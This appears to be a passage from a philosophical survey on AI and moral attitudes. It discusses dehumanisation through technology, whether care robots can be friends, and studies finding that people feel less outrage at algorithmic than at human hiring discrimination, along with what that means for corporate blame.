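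Writers on AI often look for dehumanization in how people use machines. Battaglia (2024), in *Über menschliche Kontrolle und Entmenschlichung*, points out that earlier analyses mostly dealt with what people do to one another, as in genocides and civil wars. Battaglia extends the concept to what people do through autonomous systems, and pays special attention to cases where nobody has meaningful control over them. This seems to place much of the wrong in the loss of control, whatever is going on inside the machine.

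van der Gun and Guest (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, are concerned with "non-intentional dehumanisation", which can happen even when a system achieves a good goal perfectly. An electronic health record may help doctors diagnose more people by comparing each patient with others like her. But it also encourages them to treat her as one of a group, whereas a stethoscope brings them closer to her. Algorithms may make courts faster and more consistent, but a defendant can't argue with an algorithm or hope for its mercy.

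They trace the problem to Martin Heidegger's idea that modern technology leads us to see everything, including one another, as resources. They add that people who use the systems can suffer too, because their experience of the world becomes poorer. On this account, the doctor comes to see the patient in a reduced way, without meaning to and perhaps without noticing. The record can shape his attitude without having one, so the account is compatible with the psychological approach.

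Monti et al. (2026) also think that applying words for non-human things to certain groups of people can diminish those people's dignity even when nobody intends it. A chatbot that used such words could presumably do the same. Monti et al. cite evidence that people more inclined to see artificial conversation partners as human are more prone to dehumanize other people. That doesn't show that one tendency causes the other, but it is a reason to be careful about describing programs as contemptuous or kind.

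### A robot that wishes you well

Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness or pleasure from a better kind based on virtue. In an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher explains that one person could get all the practical gains from a friendship based on usefulness, whereas a friendship based on virtue has to benefit both people.

Critics of robot friendship usually say that robots can't meet the conditions for the better kind of friendship, and that robot friends would deceive us. Ryland replies in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021) that friendship comes in degrees. She argues that a relationship without mutual good will isn't a friendship at all, but one that has it can be a friendship to some degree even if it lacks other things that friends usually share. She thinks we can already be friends with social robots to some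 degree.

Danaher goes further in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* and argues that robots can plausibly be virtue friends. He also defends ethical behaviourism, which *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021) describes as the view that behaviour is sufficient evidence of the moral status of our relationship with another being. On this view, if something looks and behaves like a duck, we should treat it as morally equivalent to a duck. Someone who accepts this can still think that friendship involves an inner state for which behaviour is the evidence, whereas the weak view says that there is nothing to look for beyond the dispositions.

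Suppose Ann rents a care robot that brings her medicine, asks about her sister and warns her when she is about to do something unwise. A disposition to benefit her can't be enough for good will, since her pension scheme also benefits her every month without being her friend. As with Carl and Dan, we can ask what would happen if she could no longer pay. If the company took the robot away, that would show no more about the robot's good will than Carl's car breaking down shows about his. But if the robot grew cold toward her until she renewed her contract, we would have good reason to think it had been helping her only for the money.

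*Human-AI friendship* argues that the feelings we associate with friendship are only a proxy for what matters. It says that friendship requires mutual positive intentions and mostly rewarding interactions, and concludes that people can already have real friendships with AI. A robot without a mind could qualify only if a goal that steers its behaviour counts as an intention, but we may then have to say that the robot has a mind in a minimal sense.

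The good will also has to be mutual. Good will toward a friend means wanting things to go well for him, and it is unclear that anything can go well or badly for a robot that feels nothing. Ann could want the robot's plans to succeed, but if they are all about looking after her, she is mostly wishing herself well.

In *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, Hornsby (2025) argues that existing robots cannot be our friends, because friendship requires mutual love and recognition. She calls some relationships with robots "quasi-friendships", which appear to be friendships but are not. She and Ryland may disagree less about what the robot does for Ann than about what a relationship must include to be called a friendship. A robust disposition to help Ann could give her company and someone to rely on. If she also hopes that the robot is fond of her, the disposition may not be enough.

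### Less outrage at algorithms

Most people seem to think that motives matter. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies of hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In a typical study, participants read about a technology company that received many applications from women for engineering jobs but hired almost none. In one version, an outside audit found that a self-learning algorithm had systematically given women lower ratings, while in the other it found that a human resources specialist had done so. The two versions were otherwise the same.

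In the main test of outrage, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 61.1 for the algorithm and 73.4 for the human. Answers within each group had a standard deviation of roughly 29, so the 12.3-point difference is an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.42, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. An initial sample of 240 people had not shown a statistically significant difference, so Bigman and colleagues registered a plan to recruit more.

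The table gives some of their comparisons.

| Participants in the analysis | Rating | Algorithm | Human | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 230 Americans | Prejudiced motive (0–100) | 54.0 | 72.4 | 0.69 |
| 770 Americans | Outrage (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| 783 Americans and Canadians, across four conditions | Outrage (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |

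Five other studies also found less outrage at the algorithm, with effect sizes ranging from 0.26 in a large British sample to 0.80. Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain this difference, since the gap was larger among the Norwegian participants who said they knew more about AI.

Bigman and colleagues think the difference arises because people see algorithms as less motivated by prejudice. In the study of 770 people, the type of decision-maker no longer had a significant effect on outrage once the researchers controlled for perceived prejudice. But participants didn't treat algorithms as incapable of prejudice. The average rating of 54 was based on statements such as that the algorithm "dislikes women" and "is sexist". Some people may have meant only that it kept rejecting women, so we can't infer from these answers whether they thought it had a mind.

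The results are less clear when researchers try to change the perceived motive. Participants were more outraged by an algorithm from a company known for treating women badly (an average of 5.83 out of 7) than by one from a company run by women that treated the sexes equally (4.96). They were about as outraged by the sexist company's algorithm as by the human discriminator. However, they may simply have disliked the sexist company. In another study, Bigman and colleagues described the algorithm either as forming its own tastes and opinions, like a person, or as a tool that computes. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8, but outrage was about 52 either way.

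In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied people from groups that algorithms often disadvantage. They first searched American consumers' complaints about financial companies and found 2,244 from older people that mentioned algorithms, software or similar things. The complaints that used words associated with discrimination were more negative and more likely to contain words the researchers linked with stereotypes of older people. This is weak evidence that the writers thought an algorithm was stereotyping them, because the stereotype words included "grandchild" and "vacation".

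Their four experiments are more informative. In one, 191 women read that a company's hiring algorithm was biased either against women or in favour of them. They rated the company 2.53 out of 7 when the bias was against women and 3.55 when it was in their favour, partly because they were more likely in the first case to think that the algorithm used stereotypes of women. The other experiments varied the reason for the bias:

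| Participants | Explanation of the bias against their group | Response with that explanation | Response without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 366 African Americans | A hospital's face-recognition system learned from unrepresentative data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| 380 African Americans | A car insurer's algorithm used a stand-in for race | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women | A university's algorithm relied on statistics about women | 4.66 | 4.11 |

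The figures are average ratings, from 1 to 7, of participants' willingness to recommend the hospital or their attitude toward the insurer or university. Participants gave lower ratings when the algorithm learned from unrepresentative data or used a stand-in for race, and higher ratings when it relied on statistics. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti suggest that people see statistics as objective, and so don't think the algorithm is sorting people as a prejudiced person would.

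Both sets of studies suggest that people care about how a discriminatory decision came about. But Sarial-Abi and Giannetti didn't include a human discriminator, so their experiments can't show whether African Americans or women are less angry at an algorithm than at a person who treats them the same way. Both teams also used short stories about imaginary organisations, and someone who has just been refused a loan may feel differently.

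### Whether a system's attitude lets people off

If we say that the loan program is indifferent to Ann, the bank may answer that the program, not the bank, is to blame. Wasserziehr worries about this kind of excuse. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when an employee had. If that is because people saw less prejudice in the algorithm, a company can also protect itself by insisting that its software has no attitudes at all.

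The evidence about anger at companies is mixed. In one study, participants rated their outrage at a company's hiring practices before and after they learned of the discrimination. Outrage rose from 23.6 to 64.5 when the company used an algorithm, and from 11.4 to 60.2 when it used a human specialist. The rise was smaller for the algorithm, but participants disliked the use of an algorithm to begin with, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. When participants in another study compared two discriminating companies directly, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54.4 against 59.7. They also gave a company less credit for improving equality when the improvement came from an algorithm rather than an employee. None of these studies tested whether calling an algorithm contemptuous moves blame away from the people behind it.

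Altehenger and colleagues answer the worry by saying that a system and its designers can both be at fault. That seems right, because blaming one party doesn't require blaming another less. If a manager knows that the clerk despises people from Ann's district and leaves him in charge of their loans, the clerk's contempt doesn't excuse the manager, who should have dealt with it. This reply shows that the bank's excuse is a bad one, but the public or a court may still accept it.

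Thomsen's discussion of disrespect can help us judge the people behind a program. He compares agents who discount someone's interests according to how they came to do so, and we can adapt the comparison to the bank's engineers:

- If they tested the program carefully and had good evidence that it treated everyone fairly, they were unlucky.
- If they tested it badly, or never thought about its effect on callers, they were careless or negligent.
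- If they accepted poor evidence because they already disliked the district, their dislike makes their mistake worse.
- If they knew that people in the district mattered as much as anyone and deliberately let the program ignore them, they showed contempt of their own.

We can make these judgements whether or not the program has an attitude. Learning why the program neglects Ann may still help us decide what to investigate. If it neglects her because its only goal is to keep costs down, we should ask who chose that goal and who approved it. If it neglects her because of the faulty table, we should ask who was supposed to check the table.

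It is harder at first to hold anyone responsible for emergent discrimination, because the engineers may not have been able to foresee it. But once the bank has evidence of the pattern, it can't blame bad luck if it keeps using the program. It shouldn't wait for customers to get angry, either. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti stress that a business is still responsible for discrimination when people react mildly to it. People in Ann's position may not react at all if they never learn how the bank treats anyone else.
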